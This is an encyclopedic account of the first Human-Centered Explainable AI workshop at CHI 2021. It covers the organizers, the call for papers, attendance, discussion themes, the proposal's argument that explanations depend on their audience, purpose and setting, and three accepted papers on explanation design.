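# The First Human-Centered Explainable AI Workshop (CHI 2021)

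## How the workshop was organized and what happened there

The first workshop on human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) took place online on 8 and 9 May 2021, as part of CHI 2021, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the decisions or workings of AI systems understandable to people. The eight organizers thought the field had focused too much on algorithms and too little on the people who need the explanations. They called the workshop "Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI". Operationalizing an idea means turning it into something usable, such as a framework, an evaluation method or a design guideline.

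Most of the record comes from two documents by the workshop's organizers. *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, by Ehsan, Mara and colleagues, set out the plan before the event. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, by Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues, looked back on it as part of an application to run a second workshop in 2022. The application gave the organizers good reason to describe the first workshop favorably, so their attendance figures are easier to trust than their praise.

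### Black boxes and explanations

Upol Ehsan, the lead organizer, described the field in an interview with the online AI magazine The Gradient (*Upol Ehsan Interview*). When a system does something consequential, people need to be able to ask why, and XAI covers whatever helps to answer them. The answer may be a sentence in English, a chart, or a readout of which layer of a neural network mattered most. An engineer looking for a bug might want the readout, but it is no use to someone whose bank has just refused them a loan.

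Ehsan traces this kind of work back to the 1980s and to knowledge-based systems, programs that reasoned from facts and rules supplied by people. A user could, in principle, look up the rule behind a decision. A neural network instead learns a huge number of numerical weights from data, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the network rejected a loan application. Researchers call a model a black box when its inner workings are hidden from people or too complex for them to follow. Demand for explanations grew as these models came into use where mistakes could cause harm. Ehsan's examples include radiologists reading chest X-rays and loan officers judging applicants. He recalls first hearing the term XAI in 2016 or 2017, when his doctoral adviser, Mark Riedl, suggested the subject to him. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was funding XAI at the time.

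One response to the black box is to use a model that people can inspect instead, such as a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests. Ehsan points out that even a decision tree takes training to read. The other response is to keep the black box and explain its decision afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Ehsan, Riedl and others built a system that does this for an AI agent playing Frogger, the arcade game about getting a frog across a busy road. They treated explanation as translation from the agent's behavior into English, and trained a neural network on explanations from people. In his article for The Gradient, *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan writes that the network explains the agent's behavior "as if a human had performed the behavior". This makes the explanations readable, but it also means they may not describe how the agent computed its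 move, a limitation that Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged for post-hoc explanations generally.

By 2021 the field had many techniques for explaining AI. Vera Liao, one of the workshop's organizers, and Varshney described a "vast collection of algorithms" in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), but insisted that explainability is a human-centric property. One of Ehsan's consulting jobs shows the gap between these techniques and the people meant to use them. A company had an AI system that advised its security analysts on which open ports in a firewall to close. People open these entry points for network traffic and forget about them, and as they accumulate they become a security risk. The system was accurate about 90 percent of the time and gave technical explanations of its advice, yet Ehsan told The Gradient that less than 2 percent of the workforce was using it.

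The company assumed it needed a better model, but after interviewing and observing the staff, Ehsan concluded that the analysts ignored the system because they would be held responsible for its errors. One analyst, whom he calls Julie, had been fired after accepting a recommendation to close some ports that looked idle but served the company's backups. According to Ehsan's article in The Gradient, showing analysts what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations helped, with no change to the algorithm. He says engagement "shot through the roof" but gives no figure and doesn't name the company, so the account is anecdotal.

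### The eight organizers

Ehsan was a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, with degrees in electrical engineering and philosophy. He and Philipp Wintersberger, a researcher at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, contributed equally to the proposal. Riedl, also at Georgia Tech, worked on storytelling, explainable AI and safe AI. Liao, then at IBM Research, studied XAI and conversational agents and had contributed to AI Explainability 360, IBM's toolkit of explanation methods. These four came closest to being XAI specialists, although Wintersberger had come to the field through work on cars.

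Driving research was the best represented of the neighboring fields. Wintersberger studied trust in automation, and his Ingolstadt colleague Andreas Riener led driving-simulator laboratories. The two had worked on a study in which potential passengers of automated vehicles chose which objects in a driving scene an explanation should mention. Their field also had long experience of over-trust, or relying on a system more than its performance warrants, which in a car can kill someone. So when an explanation raises users' trust, which may please an XAI researcher, a driving researcher will first want to know whether the automation deserved that trust.

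Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute brought expertise in law and data ethics. She had co-written a 2017 paper on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a decision to go the other way. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough to get the loan. This gives the borrower something to act on or dispute, and nobody has to examine the system's internal workings to provide it.

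The other two organizers worked at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria. Martina Mara, a professor of robopsychology, studied the psychological side of AI and robotics and advised Austrian politicians through a national council on the subject. Marc Streit, a professor of visual data science, ran a spin-off company that built visualization software for drug research. His users were experts who needed to see patterns in data.

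All eight organizers worked at institutions in the United States, Germany, Austria or Britain. This was slightly at odds with the workshop's stated aim of hearing from the Global South, though Ehsan comes from Bangladesh and had studied how technologies behave in countries where they were not made.

### The call for papers

A CHI workshop is a meeting within the conference for people who share an interest, and its organizers run it independently. According to Kaye and Kazuoka (2021), who chaired the workshops that year, participation is usually open only to people who have submitted a position paper, a short paper that argues for a view or presents early work. Organizers apply with a proposal, and CHI publishes the accepted proposals in its Extended Abstracts, a companion volume to the main proceedings for shorter contributions. The HCXAI proposal is six pages long and includes drafts of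 the schedule and the call for papers. HCXAI was listed as number 20 of the 51 workshops and symposia at CHI 2021.

The organizers posted the call for papers on the conference-management site EasyChair (HCXAI, 2021), with a deadline of 26 March 2021, six weeks before the event. It limited papers to four pages, excluding references, down from six in the draft call in the proposal. The organizers gave no reason for the change. They asked for papers that took "a well-justified position" and could start a lively discussion. These could be literature reviews, industrial perspectives, study results or unfinished projects. Each accepted paper needed at least one author to attend the workshop and also register for a day of the main conference.

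Review was single-blind, so reviewers saw authors' names and affiliations, but authors did not learn who had reviewed them. According to the call, the organizing committee would review the submissions. Ehsan and colleagues later mentioned recruiting a program committee of expert reviewers for the first workshop too, presumably because there were too many submissions for the eight organizers.

The proposal listed eight guiding questions. The first three were who needs explanations, why they want them and where AI systems most need them. The others covered what a purely technical view misses, how to evaluate explanations, what could go wrong if everyone adopted the same metrics, what changes when more than one person and one machine are involved, and which research questions were most pressing. The organizers kept all eight in the EasyChair call and added a ninth, on what putting XAI into practice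 in the Global South might involve and where it would differ from practice elsewhere. They had already welcomed participants from the region, and others with little voice in XAI research, in the proposal, but the ninth question made the region itself a research topic. They also asked for perspectives from civil liberties and human rights.

### Plan and outcome

The organizers expected about 30 participants and set a maximum of 40, not counting themselves. Ehsan and colleagues reported in the 2022 proposal that more than 100 people from more than 14 countries took part. They received more than 50 submissions and accepted 24. The participants' fields included public policy, machine learning, data visualization, psychology, law and design.

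Meeting online must explain part of this, since nobody had to pay for a flight or apply for a visa. The organizers credit the virtual format with "strong attendance" from the Global South, but they do not give a figure, name the countries, or say how many of the hundred attendees had written papers.

The timetable changed as well. The proposal had two three-hour sessions, starting at 9:00 US Eastern time. The CHI program published by Kaye and Kazuoka lists two four-hour sessions, from 13:00 to 17:00 Eastern, which matched none of CHI's three standard workshop slots. The organizers later wrote that participants had preferred these hours because of their different time zones. Each session began at 19:00 in Linz, 22:30 in Delhi and 2:00 the next morning in Tokyo, so the hours suited some time zones better than others. EasyChair listed only 9 May, but the HCC Research Group in Berlin, which contributed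 to the workshop, announced both days in *CHI Workshop Contribution 2021* (2021).

The schedule for the eight hours is less certain because the only detailed timetable is the draft in the proposal. Later accounts confirm some of it.

| Draft schedule | What later accounts add |
|---|---|
| Introductions on the chat platform Discord, for two weeks beforehand | Participants used Discord, and the community there carried on after the event |
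| Keynote, 15 minutes | Tim Miller gave it; length unknown |
| Recorded talks on the position papers, 50 minutes | Talks ran over Zoom, and the organizers accepted recordings |
| Panel of the paper authors and the keynote speaker, 30 minutes | The website offered "expert panel discussions"; line-up unknown |
| Group work, two hours across both days | Took place, with at least one exercise described |
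| Groups present their findings, 40 minutes | No details |
| Summary of results on the website after two weeks | No details |

The 24 accepted papers cannot have been kept to the planned 50 minutes, which would have left about two minutes for each. Some of the two extra hours probably went to presenting them. The Berlin group posted a video of what it called a spotlight presentation, a term that suggests a short talk.

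Speakers presented on Zoom while the discussion ran in separate Discord channels. Ehsan and colleagues were pleased with this arrangement because it kept the Zoom chat clear, let people who had missed a talk catch up on the website, and let speakers keep answering questions after their time was up. Zoom's automatic transcription was also well received. The organizers collected topics for the group work through a survey before the workshop, so that groups could form in advance and sessions could stay on schedule.

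In one group exercise, "papers from the future", participants imagined problems or opportunities that XAI might bring, then wrote a topic and an abstract for a paper about them. The organizers say the exercise led to real papers and collaborations but don't list any. Other details, including virtual scavenger hunts and shared online whiteboards for group work, appear only in the plans for the workshop.

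### Tim Miller's keynote

In their proposal, the organizers had planned to invite either an XAI researcher or someone from an institution that relies on algorithmic decisions, who could speak for the users. They chose a researcher, Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne, who co-directed the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics there. Miller describes his research as drawing on cognitive science and interaction design as well as machine learning. He was an obvious choice because the organizers had already cited in the proposal his criticism that XAI researchers build explanations to suit themselves.

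Searches found no title or recording of the keynote and no names of panelists, although the organizers wrote in 2022 that their website hosted the 2021 material. On 14 April, less than four weeks before the workshop, Miller gave a talk subtitled "beware the inmates running the asylum" (Miller, 2021, *Explainable artificial intelligence*). He used nearly the same title for a set of slides dated 29 July (Miller, 2021, *Explainable AI*). He may well have made the same case in the keynote, but this is a guess based on the dates.

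### What the participants discussed

Ehsan and colleagues name three themes from the discussions: tensions in evaluating XAI systems, what "human-centered" means in different contexts, and design guidelines for accountability. They list them in a single sentence and do not say who argued what.

Ehsan's own work suggests why evaluation was a source of tension. He and his colleagues had tested their English rationales by studying whether people found them plausible. Another researcher might ask whether an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. It isn't obvious which failure is worse, and the answer may well depend on whether the explanation concerns a frog in a video game or a patient in a hospital.

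This leads to the second theme. Two people can agree that XAI should be human-centered and still want incompatible things from it if "human-centered" can refer to the analyst at the firewall, the analyst's manager and the engineer who trained the model. The third theme was accountability, on which the organizers hoped before the event for "concrete design guidelines". Afterwards, they report that participants discussed such guidelines, but they don't report any that participants agreed on.

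Participants also worried about harmful explanations, and the organizers took up two of these worries in their plans for 2022. The first was that someone could weaponize an explanation, for example by designing it to induce over-trust. The organizers connected this with dark patterns, interfaces that manipulate people into acting against their own interests, which had their own workshop at CHI that year. Post-hoc explanations seem especially open to this abuse. If an explanation need not describe how the model reached its decision, a company can choose whatever wording makes customers comply, and the customers have no way to tell.

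The second worry was ethics washing, which means claiming ethical commitments without acting on them. For example, a lender could attach an explanation to every refusal and advertise its AI as transparent, while still giving the people it refused no way to appeal.

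## The proposal's argument: explainable to whom, why and where

Two of the organizers, Ehsan and Riedl, had introduced the idea of human-centered explainable AI a year earlier. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), they pointed out that anyone who calls a system explainable must answer the question "explainable to whom?" They also doubted that the user should be pictured as one person at a screen. In one example, an AI system advises an engineer on how much cloud computing capacity to buy. Too little may crash the company's services, and too much wastes money. Like the firewall analysts, the engineer would have to answer for a mistake, so even a technically sound explanation may not be enough. Ehsan and Riedl called their approach sociotechnical because it considers a technology together with the people, organizations and norms around it.

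### What people made of the Frogger explanations

Ehsan and Riedl built their case on the Frogger system, which put a game-playing agent's moves into plain English. In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues tested an early version by showing 53 people videos of three robots in an adapted Frogger game. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary: one gave reasons, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, but this was a weak test because the other two barely explained anything.

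For the next version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues asked 60 people to play Frogger and explain each move aloud. They used the resulting set of more than 2,000 explained moves to train a neural network in two setups. The focused-view network received only the seven-by-seven patch around the frog, which was all the agent needed to play well, while the complete-view network received the whole board. When the frog moved right, the focused-view explanation mentioned cars to its left and in front, while the complete-view explanation was that a more central spot would leave more time to react.

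Two user studies followed. In one, 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations: the network's, a remark picked at random from the players' recordings, and the remark three researchers had agreed was best. Half of the participants saw the network's focused-view explanations and half saw its complete-view ones. They rated each explanation on five-point scales for whether it gave them confidence in the agent, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Both versions scored higher than the random remarks on all four scales, but lower overall than the best human remarks.

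In the other study, 65 new participants compared the two versions directly. When the researchers asked which gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 chose the complete view and 15 the focused view. The split was similar when participants imagined a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

Human players, not the agent, made the moves in the videos, so the studies could not show whether people learned anything true about the agent from the explanations.

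### The argument

In the 2021 proposal, Ehsan, Riedl and their six co-organizers use this work to argue that the field should change how it designs and tests explanations. They start from Miller's complaint about "inmates running the asylum", that XAI researchers often follow their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. A developer who tests an explanation on herself may find it clear because she already knows how the model works.

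The proposal's main claim is that a good explanation depends on who receives it, why they want it and where they use it. The "who" might be a data scientist, a manager who acts on the system's advice, a person affected by the decision or a regulator. Liao and two colleagues had earlier identified several reasons for wanting an explanation: to get more insight for a decision, to judge what the AI can do, to adjust how one uses it, or to improve it. The "where" is the application and its setting. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that in safety-critical settings, skepticism may be more useful than unlimited trust.

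The organizers also point out that different communities use "explainability", "interpretability", "intelligibility" and "transparency" interchangeably, which causes confusion. They describe this with a term from the sociology of technology, interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups give the same technology or concept different meanings. A machine-learning researcher may call a model explainable because its calculations can be inspected, while a regulator may use the same word because rejected applicants get a reason they can understand. Sociologists call it closure when groups settle on one meaning, and the organizers thought XAI was far from that point.

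The organizers conclude that researchers must test explanations with the intended users in the intended setting. This follows only if we assume that researchers can't yet predict how an explanation's quality varies between users and settings. An engineer doesn't test a bridge with every truck that will cross it, because she can use physics to calculate how it will bear the others. XAI had no comparable theory in 2021, so the assumption was safe.

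### The engineer and the passenger

In one sentence, the organizers give the example of an automated car, whose engineer and passenger may need different explanations. Suppose the car brakes hard on a street that looks empty. The engineer wants to know which sensor reading or piece of software triggered the braking, so that she can reproduce the problem and fix it. She has logs, training and plenty of time. The passenger wants to know whether there is any danger and whether the car is working properly, and has perhaps a few seconds to take in the answer. He couldn't use the engineer's logs. A message such as "there may be something in the road" could help him, but it would not help her find a fault. If he has to be ready to take the wheel, the explanation must also help him decide whether to act.

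In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) studied what passengers ask a self-driving car. They showed 17 people half-minute driving videos and told them the car was driving itself. The viewers typed more than 300 questions to the car, and a researcher secretly typed the answers. Participants wanted to know what state the car was in, disputed its decisions after accidents and near misses, and were curious about what such cars can do in general. Existing explanation tools did not readily answer many of these questions.

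In a follow-up with 83 people, a written explanation plus answers to participants' questions improved their understanding of the driving decisions more than answers alone did. So passengers' questions are a good guide to what they need, but they don't always know what to ask.

The setting matters as well. A simulated driving study with 232 people found that errors in the car's explanations lowered people's ratings of its driving, even though the driving was identical (*What Did My Car Say?*, 2024; reprinted in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, 2025). Difficult driving conditions also affected passengers' comfort more when the explanations contained some errors than when they were accurate. *When2Talk* (2026) lists perceived risk, culture and timing among the other influences that researchers have found. Later HCXAI workshops added "when" to the proposal's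 three questions.

### From principle to measurement

The organizers wanted to operationalize their ideas at the conceptual, methodological and technical levels. They did not define these levels, but their plans for the workshop's group work suggest examples of the first two. A framework that sorts user groups and application areas would be conceptual, and an experiment on how explanations affect trust and fairness would be methodological. The Frogger work offers a technical example, in which the researchers widened the network's input from a patch to the whole board so that it could give more detailed explanations.

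Evaluation was harder to make concrete. AI researchers had favored computational measures, which need no human participants. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and stability is whether similar cases get similar explanations. The organizers set these beside a wider range of measures, which Mohseni and colleagues had collected from 69 papers and sorted into five groups. Here is how each might apply to the automated car:

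| Group of measures | What a researcher could check |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Whether passengers can predict when the car will brake |
| Usefulness and satisfaction | Whether passengers find the explanation helpful |
| Trust and reliance | Whether passengers take over when the car is failing and leave it alone when it isn't |
| Human-AI task performance | Whether car and passenger together make safer trips |
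| Computational measures | Whether the explanation names what really triggered the braking |

The organizers also cite the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues. Its eight items cover comprehension, satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usability, usefulness, accuracy and trust. Users judge all eight themselves, so a user who has misunderstood the system can still give its explanation the highest rating.

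Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had 149 people check an AI system's decisions about which online comments were toxic. Participants rated their own understanding of the system, then answered 12 questions about how it worked. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.014). Trust in the system correlated weakly with perceived understanding (0.204) and hardly at all with actual understanding (0.029). Self-reports are still used as outcomes, as in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models that measures perceived understanding and perceived trust.

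### How much does the audience matter?

Three of the organizers, Ehsan, Liao and Riedl, helped test the "who" directly. They and their co-authors posted an early version of the study, *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), less than three months after the workshop. The final version, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), compared 96 students taking an AI course at an American university with 83 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who reported no knowledge of AI or programming.

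Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and relying on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. As in the 2017 study, three robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons, one only announced its moves and one gave numbers. The numbers were Q-values, the agent's estimates of the future reward from each possible move, but nobody told the participants this. Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence and friendliness, on their confidence in each, and on whether they would give it a second chance after a failure.

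Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall, but they disagreed about the other two. People without an AI background had about twice the odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the number robot higher. The students judged the numbers more intelligent than the announcements, though harder to understand. Some hoped to use the numbers to debug the robot, but these were Q-values, which don't show why an agent came to prefer one move over another. Some people without an AI background made a related mistake and took their difficulty understanding the numbers as a sign of higher intelligence.

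These results support the organizers because the two groups misread the explanations differently and hoped to do different things with them. But both groups had the same favorite, so a designer who only wanted to choose among the three explanations could have ignored the audience. The evidence is also limited because the participants only watched videos and never had to act on what they saw, and students and crowdworkers may differ in more than their knowledge of AI.

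A more recent study offers weak evidence for the same point. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave 10 novices and 10 machine-learning experts charts that explained a model's predictions. Novices rated the explanations higher on Hoffman's scale, and experts were more critical of missing detail. The overall difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.082), which is unsurprising with such small groups.

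The evidence hardest to reconcile with the organizers' argument comes from Nimmo and colleagues. They tested whether age, gender, experience with AI or five personality traits predicted how people used, understood and trusted the toxic-comment system. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted actual understanding, with older and more open participants scoring lower. Experience with AI did not predict it, but nearly all participants rated their experience at 4 or less on a scale up to 10, so there were hardly any experts to compare. The two sets of findings are compatible if the large gap between people who build AI systems and everyone else matters, but the small differences among lay users mostly don't. Designers could then work with two or three versions of an explanation, which is more manageable than tailoring one to each user.

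### Can a test travel?

The organizers wanted "transferable evaluation methods", but they also held that explanations depend on context. If knowing what works for a passenger doesn't help predict what works for a radiologist, it's hard to see what could transfer. They were aware of this tension, since one of their guiding questions was about the pitfalls of standard metrics.

Their best reply is that researchers can use the same method in different settings even when the results don't carry over. In a hospital or in a car, a researcher can recruit the intended users, give them a realistic task and check whether they catch the system's mistakes, though the users, the mistakes and the passing score will differ. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan and colleagues likewise reject "blanket generalizability" and expect their findings to apply only where the context, especially the users, is similar.

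To judge similarity, though, researchers need to know which parts of the context matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many contradictions between user studies may arise from differences in participants' expertise, and asks researchers to report that expertise in the subject, AI and data analysis. Null results like Nimmo's also help, because each one shortens the list of things a new setting may have to match.

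### Guidelines without norms

Ehsan and colleagues write that operationalization "does not carry normativity", meaning that they don't want to force the field to settle on one interpretation too early. But they also want design guidelines, which are of little use without recommendations about what to do.

One solution is to make the guidelines conditional. For example, if passengers may have to take the wheel, the car should warn them when its confidence is low. Such advice depends on a goal and a setting, so designers with other goals can do something else. This fits Ehsan's description in The Gradient of his approach as an ethos of design rather than a prescriptive framework.

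Somebody still has to choose the goal of an explanation. Ehsan and Riedl describe a hospital where an AI system sets the order in which radiologists work through their cases. They ask whether explanations should nudge the radiologists to accept that order or encourage them to question it, and whether administrators, insurers and radiologists have conflicting values. Experiments cannot settle whose values should take priority. The organizers lean towards skepticism in safety-critical settings and towards hearing from people the field has neglected. These positions are defensible, but the proposal would have been clearer if it had called them norms.

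### Satisfying but wrong

The best argument for algorithm-centered measures is that an explanation can please its users and still misdescribe the model. In the Frogger studies, the focused-view network worked from the same patch of the board as the agent, while Ehsan and Riedl expected the complete-view explanations to draw on information the agent was not considering. Participants preferred the complete-view explanations, some because they thought the extra detail would help them trace a robot's mistake and fix it. They could easily have looked for the fault in a part of the board that played no role in the agent's decision.

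Outside a game, the danger is that people follow bad advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's decisions even when the decisions were wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem themselves seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a short explanation, though they are also the people who most need a reliable one.

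Defenders of the human-centered approach can reply that satisfaction is only one thing to test. Researchers can also ask users to predict what the system will do or to spot its errors, and a misleading explanation should do badly on these tests. Fidelity doesn't guarantee understanding, since the Q-values in *The Who in XAI* came straight from the agent and AI students still read too much into them. The organizers also never proposed dropping computational measures.

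But a user test covers only the cases that researchers think to include, and a false explanation can seem correct until an unusual case arises. For example, a car might explain each stop by reporting a pedestrian when its software is responding to crosswalk markings. Passengers would be satisfied and would predict the car's behavior correctly for months, until somebody crossed the road elsewhere. Checking the explanation against the model could catch the problem before then.

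## What the accepted papers proposed

The organizers later wrote that the 2021 paper sessions dealt with end-user involvement, explanation design and theoretical frameworks, but they did not list the 24 accepted papers. Three papers also posted online are a literature survey, a framework for choosing explanations and a set of case studies. The first two have copyright notices naming the workshop, and the HCC Research Group announced that the third had been accepted. These three are not a representative sample, especially as two of the organizers helped write one of them.

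### Why this and not that?

In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) checked whether the explanations researchers were building in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, answered users' questions. They took the questions from the XAI Question Bank, a list of 43 that Liao and two colleagues had compiled. They then collected 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 and sorted them by the form of explanation each used.

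Shen and Huang found 12 forms of explanation. Feature attribution, which highlights the words that mattered most to a prediction, made up 44 percent of the work. Other researchers drew graphs of a model's reasoning, extracted rules from it, trained it to generate explanations in English or looked for the training examples that most influenced its answer. Shen and Huang then matched each of the 43 questions with every form that researchers had used to answer something similar, and added up those forms' shares of the work.

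By this count, about 75 percent of the work could help answer why a model made a given prediction. Under 1 percent could help answer why it predicted one thing instead of another, and only three of the 218 papers focused on explanations of that kind. Suppose a program files a customer's email as a complaint when the clerk reading it would have called it a question. Highlighting "still waiting" shows the clerk which words influenced the program, but not why they outweighed the question mark. Sixteen of the 43 questions were about what a system didn't or couldn't do. No form of explanation dealt well with ten of the questions, which were mostly about a system's limits and uses.

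The 75 percent figure is generous because Shen and Huang credited a technique with answering a question if researchers had used it for a similar one, without checking whether any reader got an answer. They even counted feature attribution towards the question of what the system would predict if a feature changed, although knowing that a word mattered doesn't tell you what the model would do without it. The gap appeared despite this lenient method, which makes the very low figures more convincing.

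The evidence about users is weaker. Liao and her colleagues built the question bank from existing XAI algorithms and interviews with designers at IBM, so it records what designers expect users to ask. It doesn't show how often users ask each question, and sixteen rare questions could matter less than one common one. Shen and Huang also acknowledge that the bank reflects lay users, while many of the NLP papers were meant for specialists. This difference in audience may explain some of the mismatch.

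A researcher who wants to fill the gap still has to work out which alternative the user has in mind. Shen and Huang borrow an example from Jacovi and colleagues: someone who asks why an AI system chose to hire a person may want to know why it didn't reject her, or why it didn't pick the other candidate. They favor letting people name the alternative themselves and ask follow-up questions, an idea from Liao and her colleagues.

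### Layers of explanation

People don't always welcome an accurate answer. In an earlier study of credit scoring, Singh and others found that people thought it condescending and impolite to tell a rejected applicant to find a better-paid job. People found it less offensive to say that the bank would have granted the loan to someone with a higher income. But on other matters, such as how many credit cards to hold, they preferred direct advice.

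In *LEx*, Singh, Cheong and colleagues (2021) turned this finding into a framework called layers of explanation. Their three co-authors were Ehsan, Riedl and the keynote speaker, Miller. They took their inspiration from Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that privacy protection should follow the norms of the context. Under those norms, a patient can tell a doctor things that the doctor mustn't pass on to the patient's employer. Singh and colleagues think explanations should follow such norms too.

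A designer who uses LEx first asks who will receive the explanation and why they need it. The remaining question is how to explain, and the framework offers a baseline and three layers to choose from. The authors apply them to a refused loan and to a computer account that has shut its owner out:

| Level | What the person learns | Refused loan | Disabled account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The decision only | The bank has refused the loan | The account is disabled |
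| Layer 1: feature-based | Which features mattered | The decision depended on income, with a stated weight | The cause was login attempts |
| Layer 2: contrastive | How those features would have to differ | An income above a stated amount might be enough | There were more than 10 login attempts |
| Layer 3: directive | What to do about it | Get a second job or ask for a promotion | Reset the counter or wait 48 hours |

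To decide how far up to go, the designer considers stakes and sensitivity. Stakes are the consequences of the decision for the person, and they can be low, medium or high. Sensitivity is how strongly the person is likely to react to an explanation or to a feature it mentions, and it can be low or high. Singh and colleagues give an example for each of the six combinations:

| Stakes | Lower sensitivity | Higher sensitivity |
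|---|---|---|
| Low | An anti-spam check stops someone from opening a social media account | A shop recommends products based on purchases or demographics |
| Medium | A computer grades a student's writing in an exam | A hiring system decides on an applicant because of a protected feature |
| High | A business rule costs a small trader a loan | An accused person is denied bail, perhaps because of a statistical link to a protected feature |

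A protected feature, such as ethnicity, is one that the law often bars decision-makers from using. A feature can be sensitive without being protected. For example, lenders can legitimately consider income, but what they say about it can still offend. Sensitivity also varies between people. A mention of ethnicity may trouble someone from a minority more than someone from the dominant culture. Features can also become more sensitive when combined.

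If a layer is inappropriate, every higher layer is too, because each layer includes the ones below it. For example, an applicant who is offended to hear what income would have been enough will still be offended if the explanation adds career advice.

In the loan case, the stakes are high and the earlier study had shown that advice about income can offend. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest stopping at the contrastive layer and moving to the directive one only if the applicant asks for more. With the disabled account, stakes and sensitivity are both low, so they would go straight to Layer 3. Their example has an IT administrator helping an employee, which matters more than they acknowledge, because the administrator can reset the counter but the employee presumably can't. The same advice would be only partly useful to the locked-out employee.

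### What LEx leaves to the designer

The framework has no rule for matching the six combinations to layers. The loan example works because Singh and others had already asked people about loans. It is also unclear whether higher stakes call for more explanation or more caution, and in the bail case the two conflict. An accused person needs to know the grounds for a decision to fight it. But if the designer judges that even naming the relevant feature would be inappropriate, the rule about layers leaves only the baseline, which gives the least information even though the accused person has the most to lose. Offering more detail on request would help, provided the accused person knows it is available. It would be bad if a court or company could cite people's feelings as a reason for telling them nothing.

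The rule holds more or less by definition, because Singh and colleagues define a directive explanation as one that contains all the earlier layers. But a bank could advise a recently divorced applicant to try again in six months without mentioning that her household income has halved. The framework doesn't include advice that leaves out such a hurtful comparison.

Singh and colleagues leave open what makes a feature sensitive for a particular person, how this changes between domains and how a system that generates explanations could take it into account. Until this is worked out, they recommend that designers use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and judge an explanation as though they didn't know their own place in society. This may catch some prejudices, but designers would still be relying on their own intuition, which Miller had complained about. Asking rejected applicants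 seems better. Singh and colleagues report no user test of LEx, so the paper doesn't show whether two designers would choose the same layer for the same case, or whether the people receiving the explanation would agree with the choice.

The contrastive layer also poses a practical problem because it requires a system to identify what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For a loan, this can be as simple as a number. But there is no threshold to report when a hiring system rejects a cover letter, and the research Shen and Huang surveyed included very few techniques for contrastive explanations of text.

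### Three projects in Berlin

In *Situated Case Studies for a Human-Centered Design of Explanation User Interfaces*, Müller-Birn, Tebbe and colleagues (2021) found little guidance on how designers can learn about an audience case by case, because each new situation seemed to need a new setup. They proposed that researchers build a shared collection of case studies, and contributed three from their own work at the Freie Universität Berlin and the Charité hospital. They modeled their approach on Donald Schön's account of design as a conversation with a situation, in which the designer tries something, gets a result that is not quite what she intended, and responds to it.

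One project aimed to explain differential privacy well enough for patients to make an informed choice about donating their medical data to research. Differential privacy adds random noise to calculations so that the results reveal very little about any one person. More noise gives more privacy but less accurate results. The team expected a standard design process because the users and the purpose seemed clear. However, its own experts in medicine, machine learning, security and interaction design had unanswered questions, including how the method affects the accuracy of predictions and how to explain different levels of privacy. Clinical researchers would also need explanations, or they might not accept the technology.

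The team returned to an earlier step and wrote three scenarios, each with an explanation interface in a different context of use. Writing a scenario means starting from what someone needs to understand and only then looking for a method of explaining it. The team planned to discuss the scenarios with patients and clinical researchers in design workshops.

Another project helped a media researcher study large numbers of YouTube comments. A language model converted the text into numbers that represent its meaning, and an algorithm grouped similar comments into clusters. The researcher then interpreted and relabeled the clusters over several rounds. The clusters often didn't match the researcher's understanding of the material. Yet the researcher accepted the picture of the clusters without considering the method's limitations, such as biases in how the language model represents words.

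The team had set out to scale up the analysis of comments, but now also had to encourage doubt about that analysis. Interviews alone were of little use because people can't ask for an explanation of a problem they haven't noticed. So the team designed an interface that lets users open a cluster and see the comments and features behind it. The team planned to watch researchers use it, find out what the researchers needed to know, and then test how the resulting explanations changed their interpretations.

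The most speculative case concerned meetings about a patient's treatment. The best treatment depends on family circumstances, preferences and ideas of a good life, as well as on medical evidence. A physician might consult an AI system before the meeting and present an interpretation of its results. The medical ethicist working with the team wanted to bring the system into the meeting with its "own voice", so that participants could question and dispute its treatment scenarios.

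No such system existed, and it was unclear how one would affect the meeting, so there was not yet a fixed situation in which to ask people what they wanted explained. The team started from the ethicist's observations of real meetings and planned to have participants act out imagined future ones.

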